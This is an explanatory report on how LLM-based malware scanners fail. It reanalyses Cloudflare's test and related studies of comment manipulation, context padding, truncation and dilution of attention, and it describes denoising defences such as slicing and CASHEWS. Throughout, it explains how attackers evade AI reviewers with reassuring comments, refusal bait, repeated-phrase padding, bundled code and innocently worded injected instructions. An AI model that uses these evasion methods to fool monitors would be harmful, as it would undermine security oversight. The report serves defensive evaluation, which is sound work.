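The language of the comments mattered less than their number for most models. With 1,000 comments, the average detection rate ranged from 73% for Estonian to 78% for Russian. Language affected non-frontier 3 most. It flagged 68% of scripts with English comments and 82% with Russian ones. Frontier 1 flagged 76% with English comments and 83% with comments in each of the other four languages.

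Cloudflare also reports that frontier 2 and 3 were biased against Chinese and Arabic. Its figures support this only weakly for frontier 3, which flagged four more scripts per hundred with comments in those languages than with English comments. Frontier 2 flagged one more per hundred with Chinese comments and one fewer with Arabic comments than with English ones.

### Answers without a verdict

On scripts with 1,000 comments, Frontier 1 and Frontier 3 were among the models that gave the garbled answers and refusals mentioned earlier. Cloudflare recorded how often models gave no usable verdict but didn't publish the rate.

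These failures might explain why the two models seemed to improve. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its results by share of comments, and may have done the same in its results by model. If frontier 1 still flagged the same 67 scripts but gave malformed answers for 12 it had previously called benign, its published rate would rise to 67 out of 88, or 76%, even though it caught no more scripts. For frontier 3, about 17 malformed answers would account for the whole increase.

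Models can also fail to return a verdict on real malware. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) of the security company JFrog gave several models a malicious npm file that began with text designed to trigger a refusal. Claude's safety filter blocked the answer however Cohen submitted the file. Gemini's filter blocked it when software called the model directly, but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen on Cohen's own machine read the whole file and identified the malicious code.

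In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model start to describe the suspicious code before the filter deleted its answer. The comments in Cloudflare's test contained only reassurances, so the amount of text is more likely than forbidden content to have caused the failures there.

### File size

Detection varied far more with the size of the script than with the comments.

| Size of script | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
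|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100KB to 500KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500KB to 1MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1MB to 3MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The models flagged nearly every script under 500KB and missed more than four-fifths of those over 3MB. According to Cloudflare, the large scripts contained bundled libraries such as React, which developers use to build web pages, and software kits for the TON blockchain. Cloudflare concludes that an attacker can make the malicious part too small for a model to find, and no longer has to convince the model that the code is safe.

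A third of the scripts were over 3MB, so the overall detection rate of about 67% is a poor estimate of the chance of catching any particular script. The rate would be much higher for a company whose customers upload only short scripts and much lower for one that receives mostly bundled applications.

### Do comments work best when they are rare?

Cloudflare also claims that comments are most effective when they make up less than 1% of a script. The evidence is this breakdown of the English results, in which an evaluation is one model's verdict on one variant:

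| Comments as a share of the script | Evaluations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1% to 10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25% to 50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

There is no figure for comment shares between 10% and 25%. Cloudflare's explanation is that a few comments bias a model towards a "benign" verdict without arousing suspicion, but a large share reveals the attack.

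But the share also depends on the length of the script. If each comment is 200 characters long, twenty comments make up about 7% of a 50KB script but only 0.1% of a 4MB one. A thousand make up 80% of the small script and about 5% of the large one. The group under 1% will therefore contain disproportionately many large scripts, which the models usually missed even without comments. The groups over 25% will contain mostly small scripts, which the models nearly always caught.

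Size alone could explain the whole drop to 53.3%. Without comments, the models detected 17.6% of the scripts over 3MB and about 91% of the others. If the largest scripts supplied 51.4% of the evaluations in the lowest group, and the comments had no effect at all, the detection rate there would be

$$0.514 \times 17.6\% + 0.486 \times 91.0\% \approx 53.3\%$$

That would take about 1,300 evaluations of the largest scripts. The four groups with comments contain 4,072 evaluations, and the largest scripts make up 33% of the collection, so they should account for at least 1,340 of these. Most would fall in the lowest group, because even 20 comments are a tiny share of such a large file. The explanation therefore fits the published numbers, although they don't prove it.

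Size could also explain most of the near-certain detection at high shares. The models caught 96% of the scripts under 500KB without any comments, so 98% or 99% is only a small improvement.

It would be fairer to compare scripts of the same size with and without comments, using the results by size. If each size group is weighted by its number of scripts, detection is 66.8% without comments and 66.9% with 20. This average may mix two opposite effects, because 20 comments are more than 1% of many small scripts. There is some evidence of this, since 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 points in the smallest scripts and lowered it by about 5 in the largest. But across all 46 scripts over 500KB, detection fell only from 32.5% to 28.7%, much less than the 14-point drop that Cloudflare's comparison suggests.

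One model probably accounts for that fall. Non-frontier 1 flagged 90 scripts without comments. Only 54 scripts were under 500KB, so at least 36 of the 90 must have been larger. With 20 comments, it flagged 67. All the models together missed only about three of the small scripts in that condition, so at least 51 of the 67 were small and at most 16 were larger. Its detections among the 46 larger scripts therefore fell from at least 36 to at most 16. (This assumes that it gave a usable verdict on every script and that the results by model and by size come from the same runs.)

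For the other six models, average detection rose from 64.3% to 67.5% with 20 comments. A few comments may therefore mislead a particular model about a large script, but the published figures don't support Cloudflare's claim that this happens across models. Even for non-frontier 1, the same pattern would appear if the model happened to flag scripts unusually often in the run without comments. Cloudflare could settle the question by comparing each model's verdicts on the same script with different numbers of comments.

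### Did the models miss the code or never receive it?

Cloudflare attributes the misses in large scripts to both truncation and dilution. Choosing a model with a larger context window would help only with truncation.

The 33 largest scripts can't be used to distinguish the two. All of them were over 3MB, and the largest context window in the test held 2.8MB, so no model read any of them in full. Even a model that made no mistakes would have missed any malicious lines in the part that Cloudflare removed.

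Which part Cloudflare removed also matters, but the study doesn't specify it. In a sample bundle that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues print, the developer's own line comes after three libraries. If malicious code is in the same position and the software cuts the end of the file, the model will receive only the harmless libraries.

Large scripts that fit inside the window would be a better test of dilution, but there are few of them. Only 13 scripts were between 500KB and 3MB, and the models detected about 70% of them. The smallest window held 376KB, so at least one model received these scripts in shortened form too. Cloudflare shortened 47 scripts for at least one model, and 46 of them were over 500KB, so nearly all the scripts that every model read in full were small.

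Cloudflare mentions that models with windows of up to 2.8MB failed to find code that sent stolen data through the messaging service Telegram when thousands of lines of framework code surrounded it. That is the closest the study comes to direct evidence of dilution. But Cloudflare doesn't give the script's size, say whether the models received the part containing the malicious code, or report how many such cases there were.

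One result suggests that truncation isn't the whole explanation either. Non-frontier 1 had the smallest window but the highest detection rate without comments. Even if it caught all 67 scripts under 3MB, it must also have flagged at least 23 of the 33 larger ones, although it received at most an eighth of each. Together, the other models flagged these larger scripts in at most about 10% of their answers, despite having larger windows.

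Perhaps the part that non-frontier 1 received contained enough evidence, and the other models missed the same evidence in a longer text. Non-frontier 1 may also have tended to flag large or incomplete scripts, whether or not they were malicious. Cloudflare would have to test it on harmless scripts as well to distinguish between these explanations.

### No harmless scripts

All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the test could not measure false positives. This is especially a problem for large scripts, since many honest web applications are also large bundles. A model that flags 70% of malicious bundles may be a good detector, or it may flag 70% of honest bundles too. Similarly, non-frontier 2 detected 91% of the scripts with 1,000 comments, but it may flag almost any script that contains 1,000 safety notices.

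Cloudflare also doesn't break down the kinds of abuse by script size. A phishing page is clearly malicious, but proxies, the second most common kind, also have legitimate uses. A model could reasonably call a proxy benign even if Cloudflare counts it as abuse. If many of the largest scripts were proxies, some of the apparent misses would be disagreements about what counts as malicious. Cloudflare reports better results when it asks about one kind of abuse, such as phishing, which suggests the wording of the question affected the verdicts.

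Cloudflare's existing rules had already blocked these scripts. Scripts that got past those rules may also be harder for a model to detect, and they are the ones a company would most need it to detect.

Since the models are anonymous, outsiders can't repeat the test on them or check whether newer versions do better. A company that uses a model as an auditor would have to run its own test on both benign and malicious bundles.

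### Files too large to scan

At least one attacker has tried to fill a model's context window. ESET describes an npm package whose main file repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. ESET doesn't name the package or the researchers who found it, or say whether any scanner missed the script.

This could work against some models. The phrase takes about five tokens, so 50,000 repetitions would take about 250,000. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues say that context windows often hold between 200,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. The repetitions would overfill a 200,000-token window but take up only about a quarter of a 1,000,000-token one.

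Repeating one phrase is also easy to detect, since a simple program can count repeated text and flag the file without a language model. A bundled library is much less conspicuous because honest developers include the same code.

In June 2026, attackers behind a campaign called Miasma published malicious versions of dozens of npm packages. One was ai-sdk-ollama, which connects applications to language models that run on developers' own computers. Endor Labs' *Trojanized ai-sdk-ollama Delivers Miasma, a Self-Replicating npm Worm via binding.gyp* reports that the attacker left the library's real code unchanged and added two files, so that the malicious program ran as soon as someone installed the package.

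According to Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, the file with the malicious program was 4.5MB and consisted mostly of a list of 1,338,787 whole numbers. When the file ran, it converted the numbers into code and executed it. Each number normally takes at least one token, so the list alone would exceed a million-token context window. An earlier wave of the campaign used a file of similar size, 4.29MB according to SecuriTricks' *Preinstall to persistence* (2026), which relays a summary by Microsoft.

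The numbers were the malicious program in encoded form, not padding. Like a padded file, though, this one could escape inspection because a scanner that skips or truncates long files won't read all of it. The attackers may not have intended this, since obfuscation makes code longer as a side effect. In an example from Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, a standard tool turned a one-line program of 6 tokens into one of 790.

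Noirot Ferrand and colleagues say that scanners often skip files as large as this one, but they don't name a scanner that skipped it. All four are affiliated with Socket, which sells a package scanner, so they are well placed to know but also have a commercial interest in the problem.

Sending every oversized file to a human reviewer would be difficult during such an attack. Likhith (2026), writing for StepSecurity, counts 57 packages and at least 286 malicious versions in under two hours, while ReversingLabs counts 56 packages and 286 versions over ten hours. Even at the slower pace, reviewers would have received a new version about every two minutes.

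The few lines around the list of numbers might be enough to make a model suspicious, even if it doesn't read the whole list. Cohen argues that models are good at flagging a file that decodes a huge block of data and immediately runs it, even if they can't decode the block themselves. In a bundle, however, the model has to find a few malicious lines among ordinary code.

Benign packages can contain encoded blocks too. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe one such npm package, @kittycad/lib, that a model flagged as malicious because it contained encoded code. That code was harmless, but the model would have had to decode it to determine that.

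## Why does harmless material hide a malicious signal, and do larger context windows help?

When a model misses a few malicious lines in a large bundle, the software may have cut them out to fit the file into the context window. The model may also have received the lines but given them too little weight among everything else, or detected them but classified them as harmless because of the code around them. A command that downloads and runs a program is alarming in an image tool but ordinary in a software updater, so an attacker can benefit from choosing the surrounding code carefully as well as from adding more of it.

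All three failures end in the same "benign" verdict. Cloudflare's results for its largest scripts can't tell them apart.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a model catches a malicious sample presented alone but misses it inside a large harmless file. An experimenter can change one thing about the file at a time. The table shows what should happen if only one cause is responsible.

| Change to the file | Signal never read | Too little weight | Changed meaning |
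|---|---|---|---|
| Move the malicious lines to a part the model receives | Caught | Still missed | Still missed |
| Keep the same kind of surroundings, but much less of them | Caught once the file fits | Caught more often as the file shrinks | Still missed |
| Replace the surroundings with meaningless text of equal length | Still missed | Still missed | Caught |

A model may also flag a file just because it contains gibberish, so the experimenter would have to run every version without the malicious lines as well and count the false alarms. Each published test covers part of this design, and most use ordinary questions instead of malware.

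### How attention divides among tokens

Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each token should influence the next step. A model contains many attention heads, and each one works roughly like this:

1. It turns the token being processed (for a verdict, the last one before the answer) into a list of numbers called a query, and every token it can look back at into a list called a key.
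2. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the results. This gives each token a score.
3. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to 1.
4. It combines information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights and passes on the result.

Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token takes a share from the others. Suppose one malicious token scores *s* and each of *N* harmless tokens scores 0. The malicious token's weight is

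$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + N}$$

If *s* is 8, *e*ˢ is about 2,981. The weight is about 0.23 when *N* is 10,000 and 0.003 when *N* is 1,000,000. Even a neutral token reduces the signal's weight, whereas a neutral word left the total unchanged in the spam filters that added up evidence from words.

The malicious token would have to score 12.6 instead of 8 to keep a weight of 0.23 among a million harmless tokens. In general, its lead in score over the harmless tokens has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains.

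Harmless tokens that resemble the signal take a much larger share of the weight than neutral ones. If ten of the 10,000 harmless tokens also score 8, each takes as much weight as 2,981 neutral tokens, and the malicious token's weight drops from 0.23 to 0.07. Bundled libraries contain many network calls and file reads, so some of their code probably takes weight from malicious code in this way.

This example illustrates dilution but doesn't show how often a real model will miss a malicious signal. It uses one head with invented scores. A real model has many heads in many layers, and a head that detects the signal can pass it on to later layers. Models can also learn larger gaps between scores. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) adjusts the third step for the length of the input, and models trained this way predicted text better on inputs far longer than those they were trained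 on.

Researchers have measured dilution in trained models. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), a formula of the same shape closely fitted the measured weights (R² between 0.91 and 0.94). In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues trained a small model to pick the document that answers a question. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. At that size, the model picked the right document only 0.2% of the time on one set of questions.

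Individual attention heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so some of the information did not reach the answer. Gollapudi and colleagues then scaled the attention scores with the logarithm of the number of documents and restricted some layers to a few documents. This raised the success rate to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search method's. The test was extreme, though, because they had trained the model on collections of only 256 documents.

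### Does irrelevant text lower accuracy?

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) drew attention to the problem of long inputs. According to the summary in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026), models retrieved information less reliably from the middle of a long input than from either end. Since then, context windows have grown to a million tokens, and researchers have begun to test length, position and content separately.

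In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts exactly in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the padding was only blank space. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 7 points on any task, while a Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice problems.

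To remove the distraction, Du and colleagues masked the padding so that two open models could not attend to it, but kept the facts and the question just as far apart. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points at 30,000 tokens, which they took as evidence that length alone hurts performance.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) shows that hiding the padding is an unfair test of length, because it leaves a gap of thousands of positions, which the model never encountered in training. A small model had to find a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, such as random words. It was right at least 96% of the time when the filler was visible, but only about half the time when Liu hid it. Blank space is also unusual input. On multiple-choice questions, about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral filler lowered the model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while blank space lowered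 it to 36.0%.

Liu concludes that competing text causes the loss of accuracy. When the filler consisted of other statements about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But many of these statements gave a different code for the same item, and as Liu describes the task, nothing showed which one was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no statement contradicted the answer. Harmless library code doesn't contradict malicious code in this way, so the steep fall is weak evidence of how well padding hides malicious code.

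All of Liu's retrieval tests used models with at most 3 billion parameters. Arjmandi used much stronger models and compared two ways of shortening an input to a quarter of its length. One cut out the middle regardless of what it contained, and the other cut only text that wasn't needed for the answer. The table shows the results for questions about facts scattered through passages from books, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

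| Model | Full text | Middle cut out | Only irrelevant text cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

Losing the facts hurt every model, but removing irrelevant text clearly helped only the two weaker ones. The gains for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were small enough to be due to chance. In a second test, with inputs of up to 200,000 tokens, removing irrelevant text made no significant difference for any of the four models, but the test used only 50 inputs. Dilution therefore seems to be a minor problem for strong models at these lengths when the question specifies what to look for. A guard has a harder task because it must decide whether anything in the input is malicious without being told what the signal looks like.

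Losses are larger near a million tokens. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of 26 models, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 5 and 15 points as inputs grew from 128,000 to a million tokens. GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points to 5.8, with most of the drop occurring by 256,000 tokens.

In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) tested newer models on chains of citations. A model reads descriptions of scientific papers and decides, for example, whether a series of citations connects two of them. Across eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families, accuracy fell as the chain grew longer. The type of irrelevant text in the input, such as code or essays, made no reliable difference.

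When the connection ran through 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 models did no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, mostly because they answered "no". Tran and Saparov suggest that models often stop searching before they reach the answer, even though the input contains every fact they need. This doesn't clearly match any of the three causes, but it matters for a guard because a "benign" verdict is also a claim that something isn't there, and a model that stops searching early will tend to give one.

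### Guard models and long inputs

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) comes closer to a security setting. It tests 13 guard models, which are trained to flag harmful requests and answers, and counts two of them twice because they have both a strict and a loose mode. Each input contained one safe or unsafe passage surrounded by Wikipedia text that some of the same guards had already judged harmless.

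As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the guards' average detection rate fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. The share of safe passages they correctly passed fell by only about one percentage point. With program code as the filler, the detection rate for six of the guards fell from 83.7% to 49.0%.

Chen and colleagues filled other inputs with copies of the unsafe passage to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection then fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%, so they attribute most of the original drop to dilution. The comparison probably understates the effect of length, because the copies gave a guard many chances to find the unsafe passage instead of one. Some of the longest inputs may also have exceeded a model's context window.

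Chen and colleagues then gave the guards only the unsafe passage, which raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the guards were given an equal amount of random filler instead, detection dropped to 24.0%, so a shorter input helps only if it still contains the unsafe content. They also picked out the attention heads that focused most on unsafe passages and multiplied their attention to the passage by eight. This raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

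The result with the selected heads is good evidence that too little weight causes some of the misses. But that intervention recovered much less than removing the filler did. The selected heads may carry only part of the signal, or the filler may also have made the unsafe passage look innocent. The filler was always meaningful text or code, so this test can't separate dilution from changed meaning.

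### When the surroundings change the meaning

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) compared how meaningful text and meaningless padding affect small classifiers that score how likely an input is to contain a prompt injection. Biswas took innocently worded instructions that would make a model abandon its task and surrounded them with up to 600 characters of either a coherent harmless document or neutral padding.

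At 600 characters, a detector called ProtectAI-v2 gave the instructions an average score of 0.600 when they were in the padding and 0.007 when they were in the document. It flagged anything above 0.028, so only the average in the padding was high enough to be flagged. In a related test, such instructions scored 0.523 on their own, so the padding raised the score and the document lowered it.

The most plausible explanation is that the instruction looked like part of the normal document but stood out amid meaningless text. Truncation can't explain the difference, because 600 characters are only about 150 tokens and the detector could read 512. The amount of text can't explain it either, since both versions were equally long. Readable text might attract more attention than padding and so dilute the signal more, but dilution wouldn't make the padded instruction score higher than the instruction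 alone.

Only one of the three detectors, ProtectAI-v2, behaved this way. The other two, both versions of Prompt-Guard-2, scored the instructions near zero whatever surrounded them, so the document had no detection to suppress. ProtectAI-v2 is also not very reliable, since it flagged 40% of harmless documents in another part of the study. The experiment shows that changed meaning can hide an attack from a detector, but not how often this happens with the large models that companies use to read code.

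### Larger windows

A larger window prevents truncation if the whole file fits. The benefit can be very large. GPT-5.5 scored 31% with the middle cut out and 92% with the full text. But a larger window alone doesn't address dilution or changed meaning, and it leaves room for more padding.

Reading more text also takes more computation and memory. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), standard attention takes time proportional to the square of the input's length, and the memory it needs grows in proportion to the length. An attacker can pad an input from 100,000 to a million tokens with almost no effort, but processing it then takes 100 times as much attention computation and ten times as much of that memory.

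Training a model for longer inputs can make it worse at other things. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-window and short-window versions of models from the Phi-3 and OLMo 3 families, and the long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. Current flagship models may not have this problem, but a company that switches to a model with a larger window should check that verdicts on short items haven't got worse.

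### Stronger models

Stronger models seem less affected by dilution. In Arjmandi's tests, irrelevant text caused no measurable loss in the two best models. The largest guard in *LongGuard*, with 20 billion parameters, fell only from 83.7% to 68.9% as inputs grew, while WildGuard, with 7 billion, fell from 86.4% to 0.1%. Nearly 40% of WildGuard's answers to the longest inputs were unusable, so dilution wasn't its only problem. But Cloudflare's flagship models did no better than its cheap ones, so a higher price or greater general ability doesn't guarantee better detection.

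Giving a model more time to reason may not help. Tran and Saparov found that higher reasoning effort didn't reliably change accuracy. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. A token written during reasoning can carry only as much of the signal as its own attention to the signal allows. Reasoning may still succeed if one of its steps finds the signal and repeats it near the answer. *ATLAS* does report that reasoning models scored higher on average at every length.

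There is less evidence on changed meaning. Biswas also used a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector, with a threshold chosen on stand-alone prompts. It missed 80.5% of the innocently worded instructions hidden in documents. Yet Qwen scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless document about 91% of the time. Its scores therefore still contained much of the information needed to tell them apart, and a threshold chosen on whole documents would have caught more attacks. Changing the threshold is simple, but it requires a detector that returns a score instead of only "benign" or "malicious".

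### Reading in pieces

A guard can avoid dilution by reading a long file in pieces. Chen and colleagues split inputs into segments of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole input if the guard flagged any segment. On inputs of 32,768 words, splitting roughly doubled the average score, a combined measure of detection and precision, from 40.2 to 79.4. Their system read the whole input first and reread it in pieces if it hadn't flagged anything, so it processed more tokens.

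Splitting also gives a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If each segment has an independent false-positive rate *f*, the rate for a file of *k* segments is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

A 32,768-word file contains 64 segments of 512 words, so a false-positive rate of 1% per segment becomes about 47% for the whole file. Segmenting also separates code from its surroundings, which helps if they were misleading but hurts if they explained why the code was there. The guard may also miss an attack split across segments if each part looks harmless on its own.

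### Agents that search a file

An agent can search for suspicious functions, open the relevant parts and follow the data between them. This can help with truncation, because the agent can reach any part of a file larger than its context window. It can also help with dilution, because the agent reads only a little at a time. It may help with changed meaning too, if the agent checks what the code does instead of relying on nearby text.

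*You don't need long context* (2026) tested small windows on coding tasks. When an agent's working text neared a set limit, the agent condensed it and continued. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench, another set of tasks, Opus 4.5 gained 5.6 points with a window of only 32,000 tokens. These gains come from the best of several settings, so a company that has to choose one in advance should expect smaller gains. The agents also generally wrote more tokens, which raises the cost.

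Du and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which the model copies out the relevant facts and then answers from the copy alone. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of padding, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method depends on finding the right facts, as they warn, so a model that doesn't recognise a malicious line won't copy it out.

With search, the agent may therefore again miss the signal because it never opens the part that contains it, as happened in the backdoor benchmark. A coding agent can often run its program and see that it still doesn't work, which gives it a reason to keep looking. An agent that has missed a backdoor usually gets no such warning, and an attacker can give the malicious function a dull name so that the agent opens something else. A company that uses a searching agent should at least record which parts of a file the agent opened,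 so that a "benign" verdict on a small fraction of the code isn't treated as a verdict on all of it.

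## How can the noise be removed before the model reads?

A searching agent chooses what to read, and it can choose badly. Ordinary software can instead shorten the item before any model reads it, which is called denoising. The software keeps whatever can affect what a program does or what an email's recipient will see, and removes or shortens the rest. An attacker can add a megabyte of library code or a hidden story because neither changes how the attack works. For the same reason, software can in principle remove that material without losing anything the verdict depends on.

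It's often hard to tell what is irrelevant. A comment never affects a running program, but finding out whether a library function ever runs may require tracing thousands of calls. JavaScript programs can also create new code while they run, so no software can always determine which functions will be used.

### Cloudflare's recommendations

After its test of 100 scripts, Cloudflare advised companies to make LLMs part of a "denoised security pipeline" instead of using them as standalone auditors. It made five recommendations but published no before-and-after results for any of them. Other researchers have tested some of the ideas.

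Cloudflare calls removing comments "trivial but highly effective". Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tested this in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, using vulnerable C and C++ functions that they had altered to mislead models without changing what the code did. When software removed comments and compiler directives, every attack that relied on them failed. Attacks that renamed variables or added code that never runs were unaffected.

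The usual objection to removing comments is that honest ones help the model, and the evidence for this is mixed. In Thornton's test, stripping comments changed detection by only a few points. In the test by Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B found 1,552 flaws in the unaltered functions and 1,685 with the comments removed. But all of those functions were vulnerable, so the model may just have become more likely to flag any code.

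Both studies concern vulnerabilities. In a malicious package, the attacker also writes the comments, so a registry that checks strangers' packages has less reason to keep them than a company that reviews its own developers' code. Before deleting comments, software can search them for text addressed to AI reviewers. Koi caught one malicious package this way.

Cloudflare also recommends the less drastic option of checking comments against what the code does, partly to protect honest AI applications, which may contain many instructions to models. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, rejected removing all comments because earlier work had found comments useful for detection. They got the best protection from a separate model that deleted only the comments it couldn't confirm from the code.

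When a script is too long, Cloudflare recommends keeping the working code and cutting boilerplate, metadata and known software kits. Arjmandi's comparison supports this, since cutting irrelevant text did far less harm than cutting out the middle. But Arjmandi's models were answering specific questions about books, whereas software that trims a script has to identify the relevant code without a question to guide it.

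Cloudflare also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones such as "variable1", so that a friendly name can't influence the model. Sun and colleagues tested a weaker version. They made five copies of each function, changed up to two names at random in each, and took the majority verdict. This lowered the success rate of name-based attacks by only 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing every name might work better, because changing one or two can leave the attacker's name in place. But it would also remove useful clues, such as the suspicious function name that helped Claude Opus 4.5 find a backdoor.

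The remaining recommendation is to ask narrower questions, such as "Is this phishing?" instead of "Is this abuse?". Cloudflare says this gives better results but doesn't say by how much. Its own scripts fell into four kinds of abuse, so a company would need at least four questions per script, each with a chance of a false alarm. The company would also miss any kind of abuse it didn't ask about.

### Program slicing

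Program slicing software starts from a sensitive operation, such as sending data over the internet, and traces backwards to find every statement that can influence it. It keeps those statements, called the slice, and discards the rest. IntelGuard, the package detector described earlier, selects its code this way.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, measured how much slicing helps a model. They listed 256 JavaScript functions that either supply sensitive data or do something risky with it, and kept only the code through which data could flow from the first kind to the second. This cut the average package from 162,920 tokens to 403. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open-weight model, then scored every slice, and the system flagged a package if any slice scored at least 0.8.

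With slices, the model detected 72.9% of the malicious packages, and 96.2% of its alarms were correct. When it received the whole package in pieces of 500 tokens, it detected 55.5%, and 87.1% of its alarms were correct. (The study also gives accuracies of 87.0% and 75.4%, but the other figures imply about 83% and 70%. Either way, slicing has a clear advantage.)

The slices kept 73.7% of the lines that used a listed function in malicious packages but only 9.4% of such lines in harmless ones. Slicing therefore removed most of the harmless uses of risky functions, which might otherwise have distracted the model or caused false alarms.

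These results cover only the packages for which slicing produced something to read. For 44% of the malicious packages that used a listed function, slicing produced nothing, often because the program built its function calls while running. If a registry treated those packages as harmless, the overall detection rate would fall from 72.9% to about 41%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend decoding such packages first or running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage.

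### The four steps of CASHEWS

CASHEWS, which Noirot Ferrand and colleagues published in September 2026, combines decoding with slicing. It doesn't decide whether a file is malicious. It rewrites a JavaScript file so that an LLM-based scanner can read it, in four steps:

1. **Decoding.** The software looks for known ways of hiding code, such as encoded text or a shuffled list of words, and replaces them with what they stand for. Decoding one layer can reveal another, so it repeats the process until nothing changes or it has done 20 rounds. Some text can be recovered only by running part of the file, which CASHEWS does in a sandbox.
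2. **Extraction.** Most bundlers leave markers where one module ends and the next begins. CASHEWS recognises the markers of six common bundlers and separates the modules. It also separates any text string that turns out to contain JavaScript. A scanner can then reuse its verdict on a library that it has already checked in another package.
3. **Slicing.** CASHEWS removes functions that nothing in the file can reach. It then traces backwards from sensitive operations, and from anything the file makes available to other programs, and keeps the statements that can affect them.
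4. **Shortening.** CASHEWS replaces very long names with short neutral ones. It cuts the middle out of long strings and lists, and for the longest ones it notes how much it removed. It keeps more of a web address than of other text, because the site's name can be evidence.

CASHEWS also deletes all comments. It skips slicing if it finds no sensitive operation to start from, or if the file can generate code and run it, because slicing could then discard the attack.

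### Following one suspicious line

Suppose a weather widget contains 240,000 tokens, too many for a model with a 200,000-token window. A map library accounts for 200,000 of them, including a list of coordinates that takes up 150,000. A date library takes up 30,000, and the developer's own module takes up 10,000. One line in the developer's module sends the computer's environment settings, which often contain passwords, to an outside address. The address is written in Base64, a standard encoding that makes it look like a random string of letters and digits. All the numbers are invented.

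| Step | What happens to the file | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The outside address becomes readable | 240,000 |
| Extraction | The two libraries and the developer's module become separate units | 240,000 |
| Slicing | Unused date functions disappear; the suspicious line and the code that gathers the settings stay | 220,000 |
| Shortening | Only the first and last few coordinates remain | 70,000 |

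Once the noise is removed, the model can read the whole file, and the suspicious line makes up a larger share of it. The model still has to recognise that a weather widget has no reason to send passwords anywhere.

A real file may remain too large even after all four steps. CASHEWS then ranks the units by how many sensitive operations and sources of sensitive data they contain, and the scanner reads only the top three. This works if the malicious code is in one of them. In a bundle with dozens of libraries, a harmless networking library could easily outrank a module with a single malicious line.

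### The test on large files

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues collected 4,884 JavaScript files from npm packages published between January 2025 and July 2026. They tested CASHEWS mainly on the 512 files with more than 25,000 tokens, of which 166 were malicious. They used two scanners, each with three models. The first prompted the model once for a verdict. The second, based on SocketAI, prompted it for a verdict, then for a critique of that verdict, and then for the best version.

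The table compares the original files with the files after CASHEWS, including the top-three selection where necessary. If the scanner couldn't analyse a file, that counts as a "benign" verdict.

| Scanner and model | Files analysed | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question, GPT-5 nano | 69.5% → 100% | 36.7% → 21.1% | 1.2% → 2.9% |
| Single question, GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7% → 100% | 34.9% → 19.3% | 0% → 0% |
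| Single question, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.7% → 100% | 34.3% → 15.7% | 0% → 0.9% |
| Three stages, GPT-5 nano | 69.1% → 98.8% | 30.1% → 16.3% | 1.2% → 2.6% |
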